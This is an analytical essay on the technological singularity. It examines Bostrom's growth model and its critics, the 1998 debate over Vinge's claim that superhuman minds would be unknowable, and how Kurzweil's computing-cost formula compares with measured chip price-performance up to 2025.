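If a system does its own design work, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that intelligence increases at a rate proportional to I².

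Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first simulated brain, give a system more to read (perhaps the whole Library of Congress), or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are likely, but not that they would lead to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for instance, and its benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that systems might start to apply general reasoning to their own improvement. Thorstad replies that there is no evidence for these possibilities.

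Bostrom appeals to history to support the formula 1/I. If capacity doubled every 18 months with constant effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier just as the formula describes. Thorstad answers that hardware isn't intelligence and that the effort wasn't constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteen-fold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, so Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth.

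But Bostrom defines recalcitrance by the effort per unit of intelligence gained, not per doubling. At a doubling every two years, chips gained a factor of about three million over those 43 years. Eighteen times the effort therefore added about three million times as many transistors per year, so the effort per transistor fell about 165,000-fold. If intelligence is measured by capacity, recalcitrance fell nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed, and growth in his model would still be hyperbolic, with an exponent of about 1.8. Thorstad's conclusion follows only if each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of intelligence, in which case the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteen-fold. His case against Bostrom therefore depends on his claim about performance, which in turn depends on which scale is right for intelligence.

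### Replies to the philosophical sceptics

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author responded to recent philosophical criticism in a paper, which they introduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, but has better arguments for it and faces less compelling objections. They also defend the strong growth assumptions with data on machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophers, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

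The weaker claim avoids much of Thorstad's criticism, which mainly concerns growth over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling research productivity may not greatly threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". But the weaker claim also gives less support to Vinge's conclusion, which requires minds far beyond ours and not just a few years of unusually fast progress.

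In the comments on the post, a reader questioned its assumption that research effort grows in proportion to the computing power available to run AI researchers. Language models, the reader pointed out, need exponentially more computing to get linear gains in accuracy, an objection close to Thorstad's fifth reason. The author replied that extra computing can also run more copies of an AI researcher, which work on different problems at once. The author gave the example of duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Every copy would be as good as Ava, whereas hiring more people means settling for weaker candidates.

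The reader agreed that a few copies would add roughly proportional output, but thought a company made up only of Avas would share all her blind spots. This seems a fair limit on the reply. Even so, research could still speed up more than any one system improves, because cheaper computing also increases the number of researchers.

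## Is a future we cannot describe a usable definition?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a written exchange about Vinge's version of the singularity, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He explained that conversations on the subject usually ranged too widely to examine any one point for long. Of the 34 people he invited to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Anyone could then join the discussion for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life.

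In his replies to commentators, Vinge said that people had usually doubted whether machines could ever match human minds. Most of these commentators accepted that machines could. Their most frequent complaint was about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### The objections of 1998

Bostrom found three claims mixed together in the idea of the singularity: that technical progress will become extremely fast, that people will create superintelligence, and that nobody can predict what happens afterwards. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, people should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one whose nature Vinge got wrong. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but wanted an answer so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

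Bostrom also pointed out that the claim about prediction is a strong one. Anyone who believed that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity would have no reason to try to make it go well, because no action would have foreseeable results. He thought people could predict several things. A superintelligence would probably colonise space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. And since people will build the first such minds, their values may determine what the world becomes, unless they make a serious mistake.

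Vinge liked to say that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. Theories of language, logic and computation all draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Humans are already on the general side, so somebody could explain the nature of a much more capable mind to us, even if we couldn't follow everything it did. Hanson's argument has an advantage over Vinge's comparison because it identifies the ability that goldfish lack.

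Damien Sullivan, another commentator, went further and proposed that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can comprehend the same things. He argued that a person with enough time and memory can carry out any computation, so a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a large computer differs from a small one. He conceded that if he was wrong, he might never find out. He also said little about the difference between carrying out steps and understanding them. A person working at one step per second would need about 32 years to do what a computer running at a billion steps per second does in one second, and might still not understand the computation at the end.

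The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He said that predicting something only means giving different probabilities to different outcomes. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain who would win, but the evidence made a victory for Bill Clinton very likely. People can also exclude some futures, because even a dominant machine has to obey physics and mathematics. It almost certainly can't signal faster than light, for example, and computer scientists have proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about the politics or economy of such a future, since forecasters find these hard enough to predict in existing societies.

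Some commentators objected more to the claim's effects than to the claim itself. Peter McCluskey thought the mathematical sound of "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking and proposed "transcendence" instead. Damien Broderick relayed Sandberg's complaint that the phrase "we cannot predict anything" ends discussion much as an appeal to God's will does. Hanson said that many of Vinge's fans scolded people for even attempting an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

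Others doubted that the break would be so sharp. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superhuman mind would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford accepted that a small group might advance beyond what we can foresee, but thought most of humanity would barely notice.

Yudkowsky took the opposite side. In his view, the assumptions people use to imagine any future come from evolution, ordinary physics and the conflicts of mortals, and none of these would survive. He answered the question of what life will be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet in the same commentary he made a definite forecast, that our bodies and our society will disappear.

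### What Vinge gave up

Vinge reduced his concept to two points. The first is that another few years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. The second is that this intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge knew that this is much milder than "completely unknowable". He wrote that he had no "killer argument" for the strong version, although his intuition still favoured it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In that view, the conscious part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a human mind. It would make decisions using a vast amount of work done by unconscious parts, so it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People can imagine this fairly well because their own minds work that way to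 some extent.

Vinge also explained that he had liked the word "singularity" because, in general relativity, it suggests a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. On this reading, a singularity is a limit of a particular model, and a better model might cover what the old one couldn't. He agreed with McCluskey that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggests something becomes infinite.

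On 7 September Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked to use the word. He now saw timing as the main dispute. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants may become very hard to imagine if they keep improving their technology for a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that the same change would begin within decades and take only a few years.

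Nine days later, Hanson gave up on a focused debate. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast weren't part of the concept. This is slightly unfair, because Vinge also said what kind of change he expected. But "less understandable" is a matter of degree. Only the word "qualitatively" implies a break, and Vinge offered no test of when a difference in degree becomes a difference in quality. He seems to have kept to the milder wording afterwards, at least some of the time. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* paraphrases a March 2008 interview in which he spoke of a future that becomes difficult for us to comprehend.

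### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Part of the disagreement came from the word, which people used in at least four senses. In the weakest sense, the details are unknown but people can still make firm predictions of the outcome. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote much of the text, as people become more confident that a chess program is strong, they become surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

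Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player to show that beliefs about an opponent's next move are separate from beliefs about who will win. Suppose a person playing against the chess computer Deep Blue assigns a probability to each move it might make next. If there are 20 legal moves and the person has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. At every turn, the person has the same expectations about the next move of both players, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

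A move that the person thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the person has probably missed something and should expect to lose sooner. The person knows that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to winning, and a list of probabilities for the next move leaves this out.

Such predictions are easy in chess, because everyone knows what Deep Blue is trying to achieve and it can act only on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. A superhuman mind at work in the world has no such boundary, and people may not know its goals, so predicting that it will get what it wants tells them almost nothing. Arbital replies that people can sometimes recognise means without knowing ends. If explorers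 found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Bostrom's prediction about colonising space is similar, because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal, but it doesn't cover what the colonies would do.

In a second sense, people have *no working model* because a regularity they relied on has stopped and they haven't yet found a replacement. This happened on a small scale when world population left its hyperbolic curve around 1970 and demographers needed models in which growth levels off. Vinge's remark about general relativity fits this sense, and so does the usual definition of the technological singularity, which requires only that *present* models stop describing the world. This sense is the most useful of the four because people can check whether a given model has failed,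 but the condition it describes is temporary.

The claim that the future is *beyond human understanding in principle* is much stronger. It implies that no later model would help, because no human could grasp the right one. The comparisons with goldfish and flatworms suggest this, but nobody in the 1998 exchange had an argument that establishes it, and Vinge admitted that he had none. Hanson and Sullivan gave reasons against it that make it doubtful but don't disprove it.

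Finally, the future may be *unpredictable only to those left behind*. Hutter expects outside observers of a speed explosion to fall behind, but he also describes the explosion from the inside. If the members of the accelerating society run on the computers they keep improving, their thoughts speed up along with everything around them, and they notice nothing unusual. If each doubling of speed still takes two years of work, as it did before, twenty doublings take 40 years of their lives but about four years by the outside calendar. They never experience the moment when speed becomes infinite, because an endless amount of their own time comes before it.

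During the open discussion, Michael Lorrey used this relativity as an objection. He argued that the singularity is only the horizon of a person's vision, which moves further away as people become more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. In a reply that Legg (1998) quoted on the list, a participant called den Otter preferred to define the singularity by the emergence of superintelligence, which would make it a real event at a fixed time.

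Vinge accepted part of the objection, agreeing that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" for two main reasons. First, people had coped with earlier technological horizons because human minds are flexible, but he thought this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" implies that the same person travels towards it and arrives, and Vinge thought it odd to describe a human embryo turning into a child as an embryo reaching its horizon. The idea of a persistent self might fit even less well for minds that ran as processes on a large computer network.

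The point about identity is a good one, and it limits the comfort that Hutter's insiders offer. People who hope to keep up by enhancing themselves may be right that somebody will understand the new world, but wrong to think it will be them. This doubt is about who would be there to experience that world, though, and has little to do with whether it can be predicted.

### Why one date should be special

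Two months before the exchange, in a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that prediction always gets harder the further ahead one looks. A forecast for thirty years ahead is less reliable than one for ten, whatever the starting year. Believers in a singularity also claim that it is especially hard to predict what happens after one particular date. Hanson wanted an argument for this claim, and complained that he kept hearing only that prediction is hard. Another list member had said that if he could predict a posthuman's actions, the posthuman would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is a "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

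The philosopher Karl Popper had already given a general reason why the future is hard to predict. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay about his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, sets out the proof from his 1957 preface. Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He supported the claim about knowledge by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to work out its own future results, since a result it could state today would no longer be a future one.

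Popper's argument supports Vinge less than it seems to, because it applies to every age. In 1800, nobody could have predicted radio, because it depended on physics that hadn't been discovered. The argument would apply to superhuman machines too, since they couldn't state their future discoveries in advance either. If this were all that "unpredictable" meant, people would always have lived just before a singularity. Popper's limit also ends once somebody makes the discovery, because other people can then learn it. Vinge's claim requires discoveries that people would still find hard to understand after they were made.

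Popper did not rule out every social prediction. In the talk *Popper vs macrohistory*, Sandberg (2021) discussed which kinds of forecast remain possible and where Popper's critique goes too far. Moore's law seems to be an example of a forecast that remains possible. Nobody in 1975 could have drawn the chips of 2005, because the designs depended on later inventions, but people who extended the trend got the number of transistors roughly right. As with Deep Blue, the result could be predicted without knowing the steps that led to it.

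Vinge has an answer to Hanson, although he never put it in quite these terms. One way to forecast is to use your own mind as a model of the people who will shape the future. This method gets gradually less reliable as cultures and tools change, but it fails abruptly when the most capable agents are no longer human. That is a reason to expect a break at one date and not just a steady decline. The size of the break depends on how much forecasting relies on this method. Political forecasts rely on it heavily, while Nielsen's physical limits don't rely on it at all.

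A real break could still look gradual to a forecaster who doesn't know its date. In 1993 Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030. If he had thought every year in that range equally likely, he would have given a 20% chance that 2010 lay beyond the break, 60% for 2020 and 100% for 2030. His confidence in detailed forecasts would therefore have fallen gradually across those years. Hanson said he saw no wall ahead, only a "fog of possibilities", but uncertainty about the date of a sudden break could produce the same impression, so his observation doesn't rule one out.

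### Could anyone tell that it had happened?

Suppose the singularity is the point beyond which people cannot predict. To test this fairly, researchers could collect forecasts from every decade, all made ten years ahead, and check whether those that cross the supposed singularity fail much more badly than the rest. A large, sudden rise in errors would support Vinge. But if the new world were beyond human understanding in principle, people couldn't judge most of the forecasts, though they could still check those of simple numbers such as population.

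People have disagreed widely about the date of the singularity. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that one version, in which society and its machines form a single organism, had happened centuries earlier. Sullivan argued in 1998 that companies are already superhuman, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that in this sense the singularity had happened or was under way. Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, thought it had already arrived for most people, who have no relevant model of modern civilisation. Lorrey said it would never arrive. Because each of them used a reasonable meaning of "unpredictable", the definition allows all these answers and can't be used to date the event.

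Vinge allowed that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. He did list symptoms of an approaching singularity: the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and people who lost jobs to technology would stay unemployed instead of moving into new kinds of work. These are signs that machines can do what people do, not measures of how well anyone can predict the future.

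### Detailed accounts of the aftermath

Several authors, including some of Vinge's critics, have described life after the singularity at length. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) covers the wages, cities and habits of a society of simulated human brains. These descriptions count against defining the singularity as a future we cannot describe.

Hanson's forecast refutes less of Vinge's claim than it seems to. Hanson could apply ordinary economics and social science because he assumed that the minds would be copies of human ones, with human motives, mostly running much faster. Vinge would call these minds weakly superhuman, and his strong claim was about a different kind of mind. Hanson also thought that the age he described might last only a calendar year or two, and he said little about what would follow. Kurzweil expects people to remain part of the future by merging with their machines.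 If he is right, the future is unpredictable at most to those who decline to merge.

A detailed description of the future shows that its author can imagine one, but it is not yet a successful prediction. To refute Vinge's mild claim, such descriptions would have to turn out about as accurate as ordinary forecasts over the same length of time. Their coherence is enough, though, to refute the idea that there is nothing to discuss.

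Vinge himself continued to speculate, attaching to his replies a scenario he had written for a science-fiction convention in 1996. It describes a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Minds merge to work on a very hard problem and later split into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. They compete like bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the losers' solutions survive in the winners. He introduced the scenario as one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added a smiley to show that he saw the contradiction. He also argued seriously that if the change comes slowly enough for people to influence it, thinking about what superhuman minds might be like is a matter of life and death.

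### Extrapolating to the point where extrapolation stops

A trend can be used to estimate when it will stop holding, so it is not necessarily inconsistent to extend one towards a date at which trends are supposed to fail. If a pan of water starts at 20 °C and warms by 4 degrees a minute, a cook can work out that it will boil after 20 minutes. Extending the same trend to half an hour gives 140 °C, which is wrong, because boiling water in an open pan stays at about 100 °C.

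Besides the line, the cook needs the warming to continue at the same rate up to the boiling point, and has to know the boiling point from some other source. Vinge's forecast likewise needs hardware to keep improving until machines match the brain, and needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Either could be wrong, but using them is not contradictory. However, computers already help engineers design better computers, so getting closer to the threshold may itself change the trend.

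Vinge (1993) dates the threshold in its abstract, then predicts that the human era will end shortly after. If everything past the threshold is completely unknowable, he had no basis for the second prediction. His milder 1998 claim allows that prediction, but with less confidence than he expressed.

Kurzweil extends his curve well past the point where Vinge would have stopped. He bases his date for the singularity on the price of computing sixteen years after he expects human-level machines. This is consistent with his views, because he doesn't think prediction fails once machines match people, and he defines the singularity as very fast growth and expanded human ability. He still has to show that the old curve holds when machines do much of the research, which is an empirical question.

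Popper's argument is a bigger problem for the dates themselves. Building a superhuman machine requires discoveries as well as hardware, and by Popper's reasoning nobody can predict when a discovery will be made. He distinguished *technological predictions*, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon, from *prophecies*, such as that a typhoon is coming, and he thought large prophecies about the course of history had no scientific basis. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places forecasts of the singularity on the border between the two, because they describe both a product of human ingenuity and a permanent limit on human reason. Vinge's 1998 wording falls on the side of technological prediction because it describes what becomes plausible *if* technical progress continues, while "between 2005 and 2030" is closer to prophecy.

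### Definitions by growth rate or by capability

One alternative is to define the singularity by speed, for example as the time when some measure of progress doubles within a year. People could then check whether it had happened without understanding the new technology. Hanson suggested world economic output as the measure, since economists already record it, and the economist William Nordhaus later developed such tests. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, doubted that output would show the change, because laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that such a lag has long been normal in economic growth.

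Any threshold for speed would be somebody's choice, as with Kurzweil's factor of a billion. Hanson considered a case in which computers dominate the economy and total computing power keeps growing at its current pace. The economy might then double every two years, growing about 41% a year compared with roughly 3% now, but he still wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. A speed threshold would also group cases differently from how Vinge wanted. It would exclude a transition to superhuman minds that took a century, but include very fast growth produced by ordinary human minds.

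The other alternative is to define the singularity by capability, as den Otter did. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's AI+ are definitions of this sort. Muehlhauser (2012) in effect takes the same approach. He notes that people associate "singularity" with several claims he doesn't wish to defend, and he argues instead for three specific ones, any of which a reader can accept while rejecting the next. They are that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI may well follow through an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion could be disastrous if uncontrolled and enormously beneficial if controlled.

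A threshold based on capability is also imprecise, because machines might pass people at different tasks over many years. A chess program can far outplay every human and be unable to do anything else. Machines could become more intelligent than any human in most respects that matter decades before they do so in every respect. Nielsen also raised the possibility that superhuman machines might have no interest in the parts of life that people care about. Much of human life would then go on as before, even though the threshold had been crossed.

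That possibility is a reason to define the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge's claim about the aftermath is then a forecast that could fail. If unpredictability is part of the definition, nobody can discover that a singularity was understandable, because an understandable one wouldn't qualify. Defining it by superhuman intelligence also answers Bostrom's verbal question. If superintelligence arrives and people find they can follow events fairly well, the singularity will have happened and Vinge will have been wrong about what it is like.

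## Has the price of computing followed the predicted curve, and can it continue?

The formula in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a figure for every year, so anyone can now compare two decades of its forecasts with what computers actually cost. Researchers count different things as a calculation and use different prices, and those choices alone can change the result by more than a factor of ten.

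### The record up to 2014

In 2001 the economist William Nordhaus published a history of computing costs covering about 150 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reviews it along with three other efforts. Nordhaus converted each machine's speed into "standard operations", a weighted mix of additions and multiplications, and adjusted prices for inflation. He found that computing per dollar had grown by 55% a year since 1940, doubling every 1.6 years.

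Computing improved at an uneven pace. In the 1960s and 1970s, growth was below 30% a year, a doubling time of more than 2.6 years. After 1980 it was around 80% a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time shrinks smoothly, from 1.7 years in 1970 to 1.4 in 1990. Computing therefore improved much more slowly than the formula predicts in the first two decades and somewhat faster in the next two.

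Nordhaus and Kurzweil both drew on data that Hans Moravec had collected, so Nordhaus isn't an independent check on Kurzweil. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different collection in 2008 and measured computing per dollar in two units. In millions of instructions per second (MIPS), it rose tenfold every 5.6 years. In floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which count only arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point, it rose tenfold every 7.7 years. Over sixty years, the faster rate would give about 800 times as much growth as the slower one.

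A third series, by Muehlhauser and Rieber, comes closest to confirming the formula. Their data show MIPS per dollar rising by 14.2 orders of magnitude between 1940 and 2014, compared with 14.4 in Kurzweil's formula. Most of that period had already passed when he fitted the curve, so the years after 2000 are a fairer test. Over those years they found a rise of 3.5 orders of magnitude, compared with his 3.8. Their 2014 figure is about one twenty-sixth of his, but an instruction isn't the same as one of his calculations, so growth is the better comparison. AI Impacts adds that growth in this series seems to drop sharply in the last few years, and that the series appears to include only ordinary processors.

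The early part of the record is much weaker. Muehlhauser and Rieber's figures rise by only 2.4 orders of magnitude in the 48 years before the 1940s, while the formula gives a rise of 3.8 between 1900 and 1940 alone. Nordhaus found that computing got slightly more expensive over his earlier period. If progress was slow until about 1940 and then settled at a faster average pace, a smooth upward bend will fit the whole century quite well, but the bend will come mostly from one change of pace when electronic machines arrived. Such a change gives no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

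### Did chips improve exponentially at all?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that there was no need to discuss when the law would end, because it had never been valid. Tuomi and Kurzweil debated this in 2003.

Tuomi first examined Moore's own claims. In 1965 Moore predicted that by 1975 the chips with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components. To show in 1975 that he had been right, he used a memory device that stored 16,384 bits and counted it as if it had about 64,000 components. Intel soon withdrew the device. Moore credited much of the progress to "circuit and device cleverness". By 1975 he had also switched from plotting the most economical chips to plotting the most complex ones anyone could make.

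Tuomi charted the transistor counts of all Intel's microprocessors up to the late 1990s. The counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. They rose quickly again around 2000, mainly because Intel had moved memory onto the processor, and memory has more densely packed transistors. The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million it had.

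Tuomi is right that 18 months was the wrong doubling time and that the pace was irregular. But his own end points, 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, imply an average doubling time of almost exactly two years, the figure Moore gave in 1975. Whether such growth counts as exponential depends on the purpose. An engineer planning next year's product needs the doubling to be regular, but Kurzweil's argument depends only on the average over decades, so Tuomi's transistor counts do little to weaken it.

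Tuomi's evidence on prices is more relevant to Kurzweil, but it seems to contain an arithmetical mistake. He collected economists' estimates of how fast computer prices had fallen after adjusting for quality. Economists make this adjustment by estimating what buyers pay for improvements such as a faster processor or more memory, and subtracting that amount from the price. In one study, Berndt and colleagues found that desktop computer prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concludes that prices never halved every 18 months.

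A price that falls by 41% a year, however, is at 59% of its starting level after one year and at half after 16 months. Tuomi's figures match how long a price would take to double if it rose by the same percentage each year. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months. Based on this study's rates of decline, the price of computing did halve faster than every 18 months in the late 1990s, and the halving time was shrinking, as Kurzweil said.

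That doesn't settle the matter in Kurzweil's favour, because the estimates differ widely. For 1995 to 2000, the economist Ariel Pakes put the fall at 17% a year, a halving time of 45 months. These studies also measure what a whole personal computer, including the disk drive and screen, is worth to its buyers, not how many calculations it does. Tuomi's best point is the more general one that nobody had a well-defined measure of computing power. Standard speed tests needed regular revision, partly because manufacturers had learned to write software that did well on them.

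He also gives a case where demand mattered. Intel's chips stopped gaining in MIPS for about three and a half years after 1982. In 1984 and 1985, customers wanted perhaps a third of what they had forecast, prices collapsed, and Intel shut about a dozen factories and lost a third of its workforce. A stall this short would hardly show on the chart that Jurvetson praised in his Stanford eCorner talk.

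### Graphics chips and the slower years

Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same drop was now apparently taking closer to twelve. She and her colleagues at AI Impacts had looked at a public collection of speed tests and at the theoretical speed of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and that developers use to train AI. She acknowledged that sources contradicted one another and that fixing one error usually turned up several more. Such errors hardly matter over fifteen orders of magnitude, but they can be as large as the entire change over a few years.

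Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, repeated the exercise in 2022 with a much larger sample. It merged two existing datasets into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and dropped older models because their speeds were hard to verify and they could not do general computing. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), a gain of about 70-fold over those fifteen years. Kurzweil's formula gives about 26,000-fold for the same period. Most of the present gap between the curve and the measurements opened during these years.

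Epoch AI's estimate depended somewhat on which chips it included. The best performance per dollar available each month doubled every 2.95 years, more slowly than in the full sample. For the models that researchers used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the difference from the full sample wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suspects that part of this faster improvement came from laboratories buying better chips over time, which makes the chips in use improve faster than chips in general.

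The rate of improvement also depends on the precision of the numbers being computed. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. An earlier AI Impacts analysis of GPUs found a doubling time of 4.4 years at 32 bits, 3 years at 16 bits, and 1.8 years for a combined multiply-and-add instruction at 16 bits, although Epoch AI points out that the last figure came from only nine data points. Neural networks work well with short numbers, so chipmakers have built more and more hardware to process them. This is real progress for AI, but it can't continue for long because there are only five halvings between 32 bits and one.

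For the years since 2023, Epoch AI has used a different method. For each quarter, its researchers divide the total performance of all the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them. A chip that few people buy therefore has little effect on the result, however good its price. They measure performance in *bit-operations*, the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, so that a chip doesn't score higher merely by switching to shorter numbers.

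By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Because the data cover less than three years, with one big product change in the middle, the average could easily have been different if the series had started or stopped a year earlier.

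| Series | What it counts | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | standard operations | 1940–2001 | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | to 2008 | 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | to 2008 | 2.3 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 2000–2014 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | 32-bit FLOP/s, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3 to 4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 32-bit FLOP/s, price of each model | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years |
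| Epoch AI, chips sold | bit-operations, money spent | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | "calculations" | value for 2025 | 0.9 years |

None of the measured series has a doubling time below a year. The fastest ends in 2014, and its growth had apparently begun to slow by then. Every measured series in the table that runs beyond 2014 has a doubling time of at least 1.7 years, so the acceleration of the 1980s and 1990s does not seem to have continued through the 2010s.

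### The formula against the chips of 2025

For 2025, Kurzweil's formula gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. Epoch AI puts the average chip sold at the end of that year at 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. If each calculation uses eight bits, that is 1.75 × 10^11 calculations per second per dollar, or 1.75 × 10^14 for $1,000. The formula's figure is therefore about 290 times too high.

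The miss looks smaller when measured in years. The formula reaches 1.75 × 10^14 cps for $1,000 in mid-2017, and the average chip was at that level at the end of 2025, about eight years behind. The delay is growing because the predicted curve keeps getting steeper. Kurzweil's milestone for 2023 was 10^16 cps for $1,000, his figure for one human brain, and the average chip at the end of 2025 delivered 1/57 of that. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the average chip will reach the milestone around 2035. The ends of Epoch's range for the doubling time give 2034 and 2039.

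Somebody who wants to defend the formula can choose more favourable accounting, and some of these choices are reasonable.

- *Precision.* Kurzweil never said how many bits a calculation has. Counting four-bit operations doubles the number of calculations, and counting 16-bit ones halves it.
- *Choice of chip.* Kurzweil's chart shows the price-performance leaders of their day, not averages. The leader in Epoch's data is a chip that Google designed for itself, the TPU v6e, with 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. It took less than 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Its price in the data is what Google pays to have it made, so an outside buyer would probably have to pay more.
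- *Profit margins.* Nearly 80% of that quarter's spending went on two Nvidia models, and Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. A commenter on a 2023 forum post about the trend, discussed below, looked up the company's accounts for the year to January 2024 and found revenue of $61 billion against $17 billion for making, testing and packaging its products. Selling at that cost would make computing 3.6 times cheaper. With another $9 billion for research, without which there would be no next generation, the factor falls to 2.3.
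- *Inflation.* Epoch uses 2025 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 2005 and 2025, so if the formula's $1,000 means 2005 dollars, it should buy about $1,660 worth of chips today.

| What $1,000 buys, end of 2025 | Calculations per second | Formula too high by | 10^16 cps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chip, 16-bit | 0.9 × 10^14 | 575 times | 2037 |
| Average chip, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^14 | 290 times | 2035 |
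| The same, in 2005 dollars | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170 times | 2034 |
| Average chip, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 145 times | 2034 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 110 times | 2033 |
| Average chip, 8-bit, sold at Nvidia's production cost | 6.3 × 10^14 | 80 times | 2032 |
| TPU v6e, 4-bit, in 2005 dollars | 1.5 × 10^15 | 34 times | 2030 |

The last row combines the favourable choices and assumes that the chip's speed doubles when the numbers halve in length. (Removing profit as well would subtract it twice, since the TPU's price already leaves out Google's margin.) Even so, the formula is more than ten times too high. The gap would be wider if the figures covered the whole computer instead of only the chip, or used the speeds of real programs, which rarely reach the theoretical peaks used here.

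Kurzweil's own later figure also falls below the curve. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he estimated that a dollar bought about half a trillion calculations per second in 2023, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. His 2005 formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for that year, about 22 times more. He reports an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, while the formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold. Hardware is therefore about four years behind his schedule, although he describes events as on schedule.

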